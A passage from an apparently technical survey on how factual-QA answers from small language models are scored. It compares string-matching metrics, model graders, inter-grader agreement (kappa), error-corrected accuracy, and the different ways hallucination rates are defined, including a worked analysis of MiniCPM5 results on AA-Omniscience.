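- About 14 percent came from ambiguous questions or wrong references.

Checking whether an answer contains the reference would have accepted only some of the missed answers. Of these, 10.1 percent were full sentences containing the reference, and another 11.4 percent differed from it by a few added or missing words. The check would still reject "Jicheng", a correct former name of Beijing, when the only reference is "Peking".

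### Newer comparisons, with smaller models

InstructGPT is not a small open model, and its wordy replies may have made the gap unusually large. *The Illusion of Progress* provides a closer comparison, using closed-book answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its prompt asked for answers as brief as possible and included either no worked examples or five. The table shows accuracy, in percent, as measured by ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold and by GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a grader.

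| Test and model | Worked examples | ROUGE-L | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Mistral | None | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | Five | 20.9 | 35.8 |
| NQ-Open, Llama | None | 24.2 | 43.2 |
| NQ-Open, Llama | Five | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | None | 29.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | Five | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | None | 58.8 | 71.1 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | Five | 63.7 | 69.4 |

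On NQ-Open without examples, Llama's accuracy is three times Mistral's when measured by ROUGE-L, but the two models are about four points apart when measured by the grader. With five examples, Llama still scores higher on ROUGE-L, but Mistral scores higher with the grader. Anyone choosing between the two models by ROUGE-L could easily pick the wrong one.

The grader makes mistakes too, so the researchers had people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, deliberately choosing ones on which ROUGE-L and the grader disagreed. The annotators found factual errors in 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L had flagged as hallucinations and 74 percent of those that the grader had flagged. This selection means the figures show which method is usually right when the two conflict, but exaggerate how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall.

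In the same paper, BERTScore, which compares embeddings, was worse than ROUGE-L, which compares wording, at separating the answers that the grader called correct from the others. The paper tested several measures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Without worked examples in the prompt, BERTScore reached 0.77 on Llama's answers and 0.73 on Mistral's, while ROUGE-L reached 0.88 and 0.83. ROUGE-L's fairly high values suggest that much of its error comes from applying one fixed threshold to replies of very different lengths.

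In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the measures with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight open models, four of which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The questions came with passages, so this was not a closed-book test, but the scoring problem is the same. The average correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5. The best language model grader reached 0.85. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.3 raised its correlation only to 0.45, and raising it to 0.8 reduced it to 0.24. Some mismatches were trivial, such as "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5".

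The averages hide large differences between small models. Token F1 correlated with human verdicts at 0.63 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.31 for those from Mistral 7B. Exact match can also misrank models of different sizes. On Quoref, one of the four datasets, it gave Gemma 2 9B 53.2 percent and Qwen 2 72B 45.5 percent, while the best grader gave them 78.1 and 87.1 percent.

BERTScore can also hide large differences between models when answers are longer. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study using Greek examination questions, the average BERTScore for every model fell between 64 and 71 percent. On one of the two exams, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 65.7 percent on BERTScore but 30.8 from a model grader, while Qwen3-32B got 75.5 from the grader. BERTScore doesn't measure the percentage of answers that are correct, so 65.7 is not wrong in itself, but the 45-point gap between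 the two models nearly disappears. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) still reports BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE for its free-text answers, but treats them as supporting evidence because they measure resemblance to the reference, not legal validity.

### Wrong replies that contain the right words

Unlike most of the errors described so far, containment can make a small model look much better than it is. Subramanian and colleagues tested models of about 1 billion parameters on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Llama 3.2 1B replied with all three options in 321 of 500 cases. Each of these replies counted as correct because it contained the reference, so the model's accuracy first appeared to be 80 percent. It was 16.8 percent in the results table, where the scoring required a single answer.

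A Pythia model's score was inflated because in 276 of the 500 cases it repeated part of the instructions, ending with the word "yes", which matched the reference whenever that was "yes". Its accuracy was 44 percent with the echoed instructions and 9 percent without them. On FEVER, Llama sometimes wrote both "supports" and "refutes" in one long, contradictory reply. Counting those replies as wrong reduced its accuracy from 49 to 23 percent.

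Subramanian and colleagues therefore looked for a match only after a marker such as "Answer:" and marked any reply with contradictory answers as wrong. The first rule raised the accuracy of Phi 1.5 from 16.0 to 24.9 percent, because this model tended to invent extra options before choosing one. Changing the extraction rule can thus raise or lower a small model's score by more than the difference between many pairs of models.

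These tests supplied both passages and answer options. An open-ended closed-book question has no options to repeat, but a model can still list several candidates, and a containment rule accepts the list if any of them is right. The rule also accepts a reply that mentions the reference only to reject it. *Not One Belief* gives the example of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", where the reference is Hopper. The researchers therefore used a language model to read all of Mistral's long answers, but they only searched the other models' answers for negation patterns.

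### When wording is enough

Most of these failures involve replies that are longer than the reference or phrased differently. Even exact match can work well if the test prevents both. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, closed-book, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They removed questions with long answers, showed the models three worked examples and stopped each reply after five tokens. When they read 40 randomly chosen replies that exact match had marked as hallucinations, only one was correct. Because the sample is small, the true share of correct replies among those marked as hallucinations could be as high as about 13 percent, but that is still far better than the results for unconstrained replies.

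*The Illusion of Progress* also found that worked examples helped. Five of them shrank the gap between ROUGE-L and the grader for Llama on NQ-Open from 19 points to about one. The paper attributes part of this kind of improvement to replies that match the format of the references more closely. However, two totals can be close because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On SQuAD, a reading test used there without its passages, Llama with examples scored 22.0 percent by ROUGE-L but only 18.3 percent by the grader, so ROUGE-L must have accepted some wrong answers.

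Short items are also easier to match. *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists and scores each item separately. A simple rule based on shared words (ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5) agreed with human labels on 89.3 percent of 3,313 items, and a model grader agreed on 92.8 percent. The answers came from large models, which may follow the list format more reliably than small ones.

A fuller answer key helps when answers can take any form. It can list aliases, such as "Jicheng" beside "Peking", or use regular expressions, patterns that each cover many spellings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested CuratedTREC, a set of 444 older questions whose references are regular expressions. Pattern matching understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 for exact match on NQ-Open, and left the ranking unchanged except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The two question sets differ, so the fuller key may not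 explain the whole improvement.

For the coke question, string matching would correctly accept "24.8" and reject "28.0" if the prompt asked for the number alone and the key contained only "24.8". But string matching can only identify correct answers, and Simhi and colleagues count every reply that differs from the reference as a hallucination. A grader must interpret the reply to separate false answers from abstentions and generic answers.

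## Human and model graders

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic methods to judge correctness. The most common method, used in 26 papers, was to have a second language model grade each reply. Only 14 of the 61 checked their automatic method against human judgments.

### What the grader receives

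A model grader is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA begins with worked examples of each label, adds rules for awkward cases, and ends with the question, the reference answer and the reply. The grader returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted, and a script counts the letters. The grader doesn't need to have learned the heating value of coke, because the prompt includes the reference answer. It only has to determine whether "12,400 Btu per pound" and "24.8 million Btu per short ton" mean the same thing.

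Studies differ in how they score an answer when the grader returns something other than a label. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts every such case as not attempted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) uses a script that searches the first line of the grader's output for a label word and marks the answer wrong if it finds none.

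Researchers also differ in how much they use the grader to do. Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, use an open model to judge only whether the reply is right, so abstentions and false answers get the same label. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) tries exact match first and uses the grader only when that fails. This saves money and recovers right answers that are worded differently from the reference, but the grader never checks replies that exact match wrongly accepted.

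### Hedged, partial and over-long replies

The table compares the written rules of three graders. Haas and colleagues revised the SimpleQA prompt for SimpleQA Verified, and Jackson and colleagues adapted it for AA-Omniscience.

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a hedge | Correct | Correct | No specific rule |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | Incorrect | Incorrect | No specific rule |
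| Several candidates and no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted, if the reply admits ignorance |
| Part of the answer and nothing else | Incorrect | Incorrect | Partly correct or incorrect |
| Part of the answer, admitting the rest is missing | Not attempted | Not attempted | No specific rule |
| Right answer with harmless extra information | Correct | Correct | Correct, or partly correct if too precise |

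Haas and colleagues had the original grader grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose labels varied most. Some added true details that the question hadn't asked for. Others gave a rough figure, claimed that the information didn't exist, or avoided a direct answer. The revised prompt has the grader judge only the part of a reply that answers the question. It also requires a model that lists several candidates to commit to one to get credit. A small model that names three cities without choosing one used to be marked wrong and is now marked as abstaining, which lowers its hallucination rate although its behaviour is the same.

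Numerical answers need their own grading rules. The original SimpleQA prompt requires a figure to be correct to the last significant digit of the reference, so "25" is marked wrong when the reference is 24.8. Haas and colleagues added accepted ranges to the references, with no leeway for counts up to 50, about 1 percent for medium-sized quantities and about 5 percent for very large ones. Under these ranges, any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 is correct for a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018.

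The AA-Omniscience prompt is inconsistent about excess precision. Under one rule, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but in a worked example, "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. A grader could defend either label for such a reply. The prompt is strict about version numbers, and "1.5" is incorrect if the reference is "1.5.0".

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a reply is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference nor contradicts it. "It varies with the coal used" fits that definition, so a generic answer counts as an abstention. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt that explicitly labels a reply not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim, and incorrect if it is incomplete. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), by contrast, forbids the not-attempted label for any reply that makes an attempt,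 even a random guess. When a grader counts generic answers as abstentions, the total may mix admissions of ignorance with evasions, and only a separate label for generic answers would distinguish them.

### Human agreement and Cohen's kappa

To validate a grader, researchers have people label some of the same replies. People also disagree with each other, so careful studies first measure how often they do. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students labeled the same 200 replies and agreed on 94 percent, and a senior researcher settled the rest. Kamalloo and colleagues (2023) found that most disagreements between annotators came from ambiguous questions, questions with lists for answers, and questions whose answers change over time. Better graders would not remove these disagreements, because they result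 from the questions themselves.

Raw agreement has a weakness: two graders who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share expected if each grader assigned labels independently at its own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

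Kazei's study provides a full example. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 784 questions and then graded its own answers against the references. Google's Deep Research, a Gemini 3.1 Pro system with web search, graded the same answers under the same rules. The disagreements that Kazei reports are enough to fill in the whole table:

| Label from Qwen3-1.7B | Deep Research: correct | Refusal | Wrong | Total |
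|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 189 | 1 | 45 | 235 |
| Refusal | 0 | 109 | 38 | 147 |
| Wrong | 7 | 11 | 384 | 402 |
| Total | 196 | 121 | 467 | 784 |

The diagonal adds up to 682, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 682/784, or 0.870. Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' shares for each label, summed over "correct" (0.300 × 0.250), "refusal" (0.188 × 0.154) and "wrong" (0.513 × 0.596), which gives 0.409. Kappa is then (0.870 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.409), or 0.78. Because the comparison grader is itself a model, this measures consistency between two graders, not accuracy against human judgments.

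Kappa matters more as one label becomes much more common than the other. Two graders who each accept 3 percent of replies at random will agree 94 percent of the time. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, two model graders agreed on 90.8 percent of their correctness verdicts, but kappa was only 0.453. Those two numbers imply that the graders would have agreed about 83 percent of the time by chance.

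But kappa becomes unstable in the same conditions. Suppose a person and a grader each accept 3 of 100 replies. If they accept the same three, kappa is 1. If they share two, it is 0.66, and if they share one, it is 0.31, although raw agreement only falls from 100 to 96 percent. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) therefore reports Gwet's AC1 beside kappa. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is small when one label dominates, so in the same example AC1 only falls from 1 to 0.96. It is steadier, but it stays high even when the grader rejects two of the three answers the person accepted as right. For a small model on a hard test, the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more informative than either coefficient.

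### Measured errors

Recent model graders usually agree with human annotators on short factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) sampled 50 replies from each model for each type of question and found that the grader agreed with a human annotator on 98.0 percent of replies to questions with one answer and 99.3 percent of replies to questions with several. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests obscure knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90.1 to 93.4 percent of replies from four leading models, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88. Kappas between two people are similar. Ilia and Aziz report 0.88 for answers to TriviaQA questions and 0.75 for deliberately ambiguous ones. Ricco and colleagues report 0.86, although their model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final human labels on only 87.9 percent of replies.

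In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol was too lenient on all four models, counting more replies as complete than the annotators did, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points, but the others ranged from 0.9 to 1.5 points, so this is at most a hint that it grades itself more leniently. The four models ranked in the same order whether GPT-5.6-Sol or the annotators graded them.

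Some of the best-known tests use graders that were checked less thoroughly. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the SimpleQA grader on two. In their 1,000-question check, they examined only the answers the grader had rejected and found 15 mistakes, which suggests that it rejects between 1 and 2 percent of right answers. That check could not reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it matched their manual grading better than three other models did, but they give no agreement figure.

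Kazei's table shows that such checks can miss disagreements with small models. In a first check of 30 answers, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with Qwen3-1.7B on every one. That result puts the 95 percent upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 10 percent. A different, stricter grader regraded all 784 answers and disagreed on 13 percent.

A grader validated in one study may also be unreliable in another. Ilia and Aziz tested a range of automatic graders on answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranking of the graders varied across combinations of model and question set. They call it a gamble to choose a grader because it worked in someone else's paper. Their check needed only 100 hand-labelled answers per combination to tell good graders from bad ones, so other studies have little reason to skip it.

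### Length, tone and the grader's own beliefs

Long answers can be harder to grade because they contain more text that a grader might match to the reference answer or overlook. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT without worked examples tended to write long statements with extra information. The annotators rejected 86 of its 301 answers, and 47 of those contained claims they couldn't trace to any evidence. A grader built on InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47. Compared with the human judgments, it overestimated this version's accuracy by 5.7 points and underestimated that of the version with worked examples by 8.0 points, which reversed their ranking. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47, and graders have improved considerably since 2023. Still, Ilia and Aziz cite a 2025 study by Santilli and colleagues that identifies length as a common bias in automatic graders, though the bias is weaker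 in graders that agree well with people.

There is less evidence on whether a confident tone biases graders. Many grading prompts try to prevent this. SimpleQA's rules count a false answer as incorrect even if it is hedged, and the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs the grader to ignore "linguistic cues". These precautions don't show how large the bias would be without them. Kazei's results suggest that cautious wording can keep a false answer from being labelled a fabrication. Qwen3-1.7B labelled 38 answers as refusals that Deep Research labelled as fabrications, a quarter of all the small grader's refusal labels. One answer it labelled a refusal begins "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General", which is worded like a disclaimer but makes a false claim. Grading the same claim with and without such an opening would measure the effect directly.

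The order of the texts in the prompt also appears to be a concern, since published tools adjust for it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a scoring method that grades each reply twice, once with the reference first and once with the reply first, and averages the two scores.

A stranger problem arises when the reference contradicts what the grader's parameters favour. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four question sets with false ones and wrote a sentence-long reply to match each version. A grader that follows its instructions should accept any reply that agrees with the supplied reference, true or not. They tested 13 graders. On SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen replacements of the same type, accuracy changed as follows:

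| Grader | Original references | Swapped references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Graders usually erred by rejecting a reply that clearly matched the false reference. Larger graders were not reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. Some of the random swaps were absurd, such as giving a person who never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. When the replacements were plausible, GPT-4o's score fell only to 77.1 percent.

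How much this distorts an ordinary test depends on when the conflict arises. Lee and colleagues also took questions that a grader had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the replacement reference. The grader's accuracy was nearly the same with the original reference as with the replacement. This suggests that a grader can usually apply a correct reference even if it would have answered differently. The distortion is greater for widely known facts, so on a real test it should appear mainly where the answer key is wrong or out of date. In those cases the grader may judge the answer more accurately than the key would, but the score no longer measures agreement with the key.

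### Small models as graders

A small model that can't answer a question may still be able to grade answers to it when given a reference answer, since comparing two short texts takes less knowledge than producing one. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), people graded 800 replies from four leading models to hard science and general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model used without a reasoning step, agreed with the human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The paper cites a similar result from business and finance, where small graders with a reference answer did better than larger ones without it. In Ilia and Aziz's tests, Llama-3.1-8B was among the best graders for TriviaQA, even though it was grading its own answers.

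The evidence is weaker at the smallest sizes. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 46 answers that Deep Research did not, and Kazei attributes almost all of them to leniency towards partial matches. It rejected only 7 that Deep Research accepted. A grader of this size is probably good enough to compare two versions of a prompt when the difference is large, but it is a poor choice for measuring how often a weak model is right. On a hard test, nearly all of a weak model's answers are wrong, and a lenient grader could accept any of them.

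### Grader error when few answers are right

Suppose a model answers 8 percent of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 7.2 of the 8 right ones and 9.2 of the 92 wrong ones. The reported accuracy is 16.4 percent, twice the true figure, and more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. The same grader does far less harm to a strong model:

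| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8% |
| 8% | 7.2 | 9.2 | 16.4% |
| 50% | 45.0 | 5.0 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 72.0 | 2.0 | 74.0% |

The top row shows the smallest Gemma 3 model's accuracy on SimpleQA, and almost all of its reported score would be grader error. Grader error also makes the differences between models look smaller. A model that is right nearly four times as often as another (8 against 2.2 percent) appears to be right only 1.4 times as often.

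If both acceptance rates are known, the error can be undone. Call the true accuracy θ, the true acceptance rate t and the false acceptance rate f. The reported share p is made up of accepted right answers and accepted wrong ones:

p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

In the example, the formula gives (0.164 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.08, the true rate of 8 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

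Kazei's table gives measured error rates for a grader, if Deep Research is treated as correct. As a grader, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 189 of 196 right answers (96.4 percent) and 46 of 588 others (7.8 percent). Its grades give an accuracy of 30.0 percent, which falls to 25.0 percent after correcting for these errors. At the same error rates, a model with a true accuracy of 2.2 percent would score 9.8 percent.

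In practice, the two rates have to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample of replies with human labels, and a small set is not much use for a weak model. With 200 labelled replies from the 8 percent model, about 184 are wrong. A false acceptance rate of 10 percent measured on 184 replies has a 95 percent interval of roughly 5.7 to 14.3 percent. Putting those limits into the formula gives a corrected accuracy between 2.8 and 12.7 percent, even if the true acceptance rate is known exactly. With 2,000 labelled replies, the range narrows to 6.4 to 9.5 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the calibration set, and a method for choosing that set to shorten the interval.

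*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out two further limits. First, the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small. If a grader accepts 60 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected accuracy. Second, using one calibration set for several models assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. That assumption looks risky, because one grader overrated the first of Kamalloo and colleagues' two versions of InstructGPT and underrated the second.

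An alternative in the same paper, called PPI++, starts from the accuracy people measured on the labelled sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's acceptance rate on the full test and its rate on that sample, choosing the fraction that minimises the estimate's variance. Labelling some replies from each model under test removes the need to assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every model.

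### Checking long answers fact by fact

A single label works for an answer that contains one fact, but a grader needs to judge a paragraph in smaller units. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) splits the reference into five facts, each with a short question and a short answer, and scores the long answer 1 or 0 on each. Both a false statement and one that isn't specific enough get a 0, so the total doesn't separate falsehood from omission. Labeling each fact as stated, contradicted or absent does separate them.

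Suppose the question is what coal coke is and how producers make it, and the reference has five key facts:

1. Coke is a solid fuel that comes from coal.
2. The coal is bituminous.
3. Producers heat it without air.
4. The temperature reaches about 1,000 °C.
5. The heating value is 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

A generic answer might read: "Coke is a solid fuel that comes from coal. Its properties depend on the coal, and it has several industrial uses." A fabricated one might read: "Coke is a solid fuel that comes from coal. Producers roast lignite in a stream of hot air, and the heating value is 28.0 million Btu per short ton." Both state the first fact. The generic answer leaves out the other four, while the fabricated one contradicts the second, third and fifth and leaves out only the fourth, the temperature.

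| Answer | Stated | Contradicted | Absent | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Fabricated | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 4 |

When the only scores are 1 and 0, both answers get 20 percent. They differ in the number of contradictions, and a reader who acted on the second answer would be much worse off.

The last column is based on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore starts from the answer instead of the reference. It breaks a long answer into small separate claims and, as Ricco and colleagues describe it, checks them against reliable sources. The score is the share of claims that the sources support. The fabricated answer scores only 25 percent, but the generic one scores 100 percent despite saying almost nothing. A model can also raise its score by padding. Adding six true but trivial sentences would take the fabricated answer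 from 1 in 4 to 7 in 10 without removing any errors.

Key facts have the opposite weakness. If the fabricated answer added that a monk invented coke in 1612, none of the five facts would cover the claim, so the grader could not record the error. Claim-by-claim checking would catch it, but requires a source that covers whatever the model mentions and a separate verdict for every claim. So far, this work is difficult for small models. In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrovic and colleagues (2025) had five small open models locate the factual errors in a text. Combining the models' verdicts by vote gave promising results, but a set of hand-picked cases remained hard.

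## From verdicts to rates: accuracy, hallucination and abstention

Once every reply has a verdict, researchers convert the counts into rates. They use different denominators, and the choice can change which of two small models looks more truthful.

### One count of errors, several denominators

AA-Omniscience has four verdicts, so four counts sum up a model's test: c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions. They add up to N, the number of questions. Five measures follow from them:

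- Accuracy = c / N
- Attempt rate = (c + p + i) / N
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Error rate among attempts = i / (c + p + i)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The error rate among attempts excludes abstentions, so it is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

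Some papers instead divide wrong answers by all questions, as KGHaluBench does in reporting 30.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A "hallucination rate" reported without a formula could be any of the three.

Partly correct answers count as attempts but not as errors. If a model answers the coke question with the partly correct "25" instead of the incorrect "28.0", both its hallucination rate and its error rate among attempts go down. The index scores "25" as zero, the same as "I don't know".

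### Eight right answers and about twenty wrong ones

MiniCPM5-2B is an open 2.6-billion-parameter model from OpenBMB, a Chinese group. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience, published the model's results on that benchmark in September. The model attempted 29 percent of the questions and answered 8 percent of all questions correctly, for an index of −12. Its non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, was 78 percent.

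The article doesn't give the number of wrong answers, but an index of −12 means 12 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. With 8 right, about 20 must be wrong. That leaves roughly 1 partly correct answer and 71 abstentions.

| Wrong answers divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20 / 92 | 22% |
| Attempts | 20 / 29 | 69% |

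The 22 percent agrees with the published 78. The 69 percent is calculated from rounded scores, so the true value could be anywhere from about 67 to 72 percent. About seven in ten of the model's answers were wrong, so the hallucination rate of 22 percent is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

The same article gives an accuracy of 16 percent and an index of −53 for Qwen3.5 9B, a larger open model from Alibaba. The remaining figures for Qwen in this table are derived from those two rounded scores:

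| Measure | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 16% |
| Attempt rate | 29% | At least 85% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | About 20 | About 69 |
| Hallucination rate | 22% | About 82% |
| Error rate among attempts | About 69% | About 69 to 81% |
| Omniscience Index | −12 | −53 |

Qwen's error rate is given as a range because the number of partly correct replies among the other 15 is unknown. Qwen is twice as accurate as MiniCPM5-2B, but its hallucination rate is nearly four times as high. Its error rate among attempted answers is between 0 and about 12 points higher, so an answer from MiniCPM5-2B is at best modestly more trustworthy than one from Qwen. The main difference is that MiniCPM5-2B gives far fewer answers.

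For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model above the usual size limit for small models, the article gives only an index of −63. That implies a hallucination rate of at least 63 percent, but the rate could be much higher and can't be calculated without the model's accuracy.

The ranking of large models also depends on the metric. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 and 26 percent. Those figures imply indices of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, which puts Haiku slightly ahead. If partly correct answers are ignored, the two models were about equally likely to be wrong when they attempted an answer, with error rates of about 56 percent for GPT-5 and 58 percent for Haiku.

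### A hallucination rate of 1 percent

An extreme case came in May 2026 from a smaller model in the same family, MiniCPM5-1B. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports an index of −1 for the model, which declined to answer the vast majority of the questions. Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. These included OpenBMB's own MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, which scored −85. Artificial Analysis (2026) had noted that model's weak recall and frequent hallucination two weeks earlier.

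On the leaderboard for the original 6,000 questions, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1 percent. The runner-up, G9v3-3B, has 12 percent. The accuracy isn't stated, but it can be worked out. Write I for the index divided by 100, H for the hallucination rate and A for accuracy. Wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions, so

I = A − H(1 − A)

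and therefore

A = (I + H) / (1 + H)

For MiniCPM5-2B, this gives an accuracy of (−0.12 + 0.22) / 1.22, or 8 percent, which matches the published figure. For MiniCPM5-1B, which has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, it gives zero, or at most about 1 percent allowing for rounding. This is an estimate because the index and the hallucination rate may come from different graders.

Artificial Analysis reads the result favourably. Its article calls abstaining instead of guessing "the more honest posture" and says the index is right to credit it. OpenBMB, the model's developer, was more guarded. On the model's download page, a user asked how it could beat leading commercial models with almost no hallucinations, and whether there was some mistake. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions are beyond a model of this size. Frequent refusals can produce a high non-hallucination rate even if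 the model doesn't retrieve the right facts, so the figure must be read with the answer rate and accuracy. For that reason, OpenBMB had left the result out of the model's published description.

The two readings are compatible because one describes the model's behavior and the other its knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B will almost never give a false answer to a specialist question, which is a real advantage over a model that scores −85, but it will almost never give a true one either. Among the few answers it did give, wrong ones outnumbered right ones. Calling its refusals "honest" is also generous, because they might be indiscriminate. Refusals indicate ignorance only if the model refuses more often when it lacks the answer, and a test on which it lacks nearly every answer can't show whether it does.

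Jackson and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025, noting that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and rank fourth among their 36 models. They considered this a rare case because the lowest attempt rate they had seen was 42 percent and the next lowest was 65 percent. Within a year, small models were attempting well under 42 percent of questions.

### Newer versions and newer scores

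The tests behind the published scores have changed several times, so the dates of the scores matter. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AA-Omniscience grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. The MiniCPM5-1B article appeared in May, before that change, and the MiniCPM5-2B article in September, after it. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall Intelligence Index, but the index combines many tests, so this doesn't show how far any small model moved on AA-Omniscience alone. A difference of a point or two between the two articles would mean little.

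The October change was larger. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Its new leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, renames the index "Net Score" and notes that most models score lower because the questions changed. If a model scored −12 in September and −20 on the new version, that doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

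The latest scores for fairly small open models are from 2 December. In an article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports net scores of −2 for that model, −6 for Qwen3.8 27B and −11 for K2 Horizon MoVA 36B. All three have more than 10 billion parameters, although MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B uses only 2.77 billion of its 15 billion for each token. The article calls knowledge a relative strength of the model, but a net score of −2 can't establish that, because it could come from 30 right answers and 32 wrong ones or from 1 right and 3 wrong.

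The May results for MiniCPM5-1B cover only its non-reasoning mode, in which it replies directly. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* page lists seven benchmarks for the mode in which it reasons first, but AA-Omniscience isn't among them, so it is unknown whether the model still refuses so often after reasoning.

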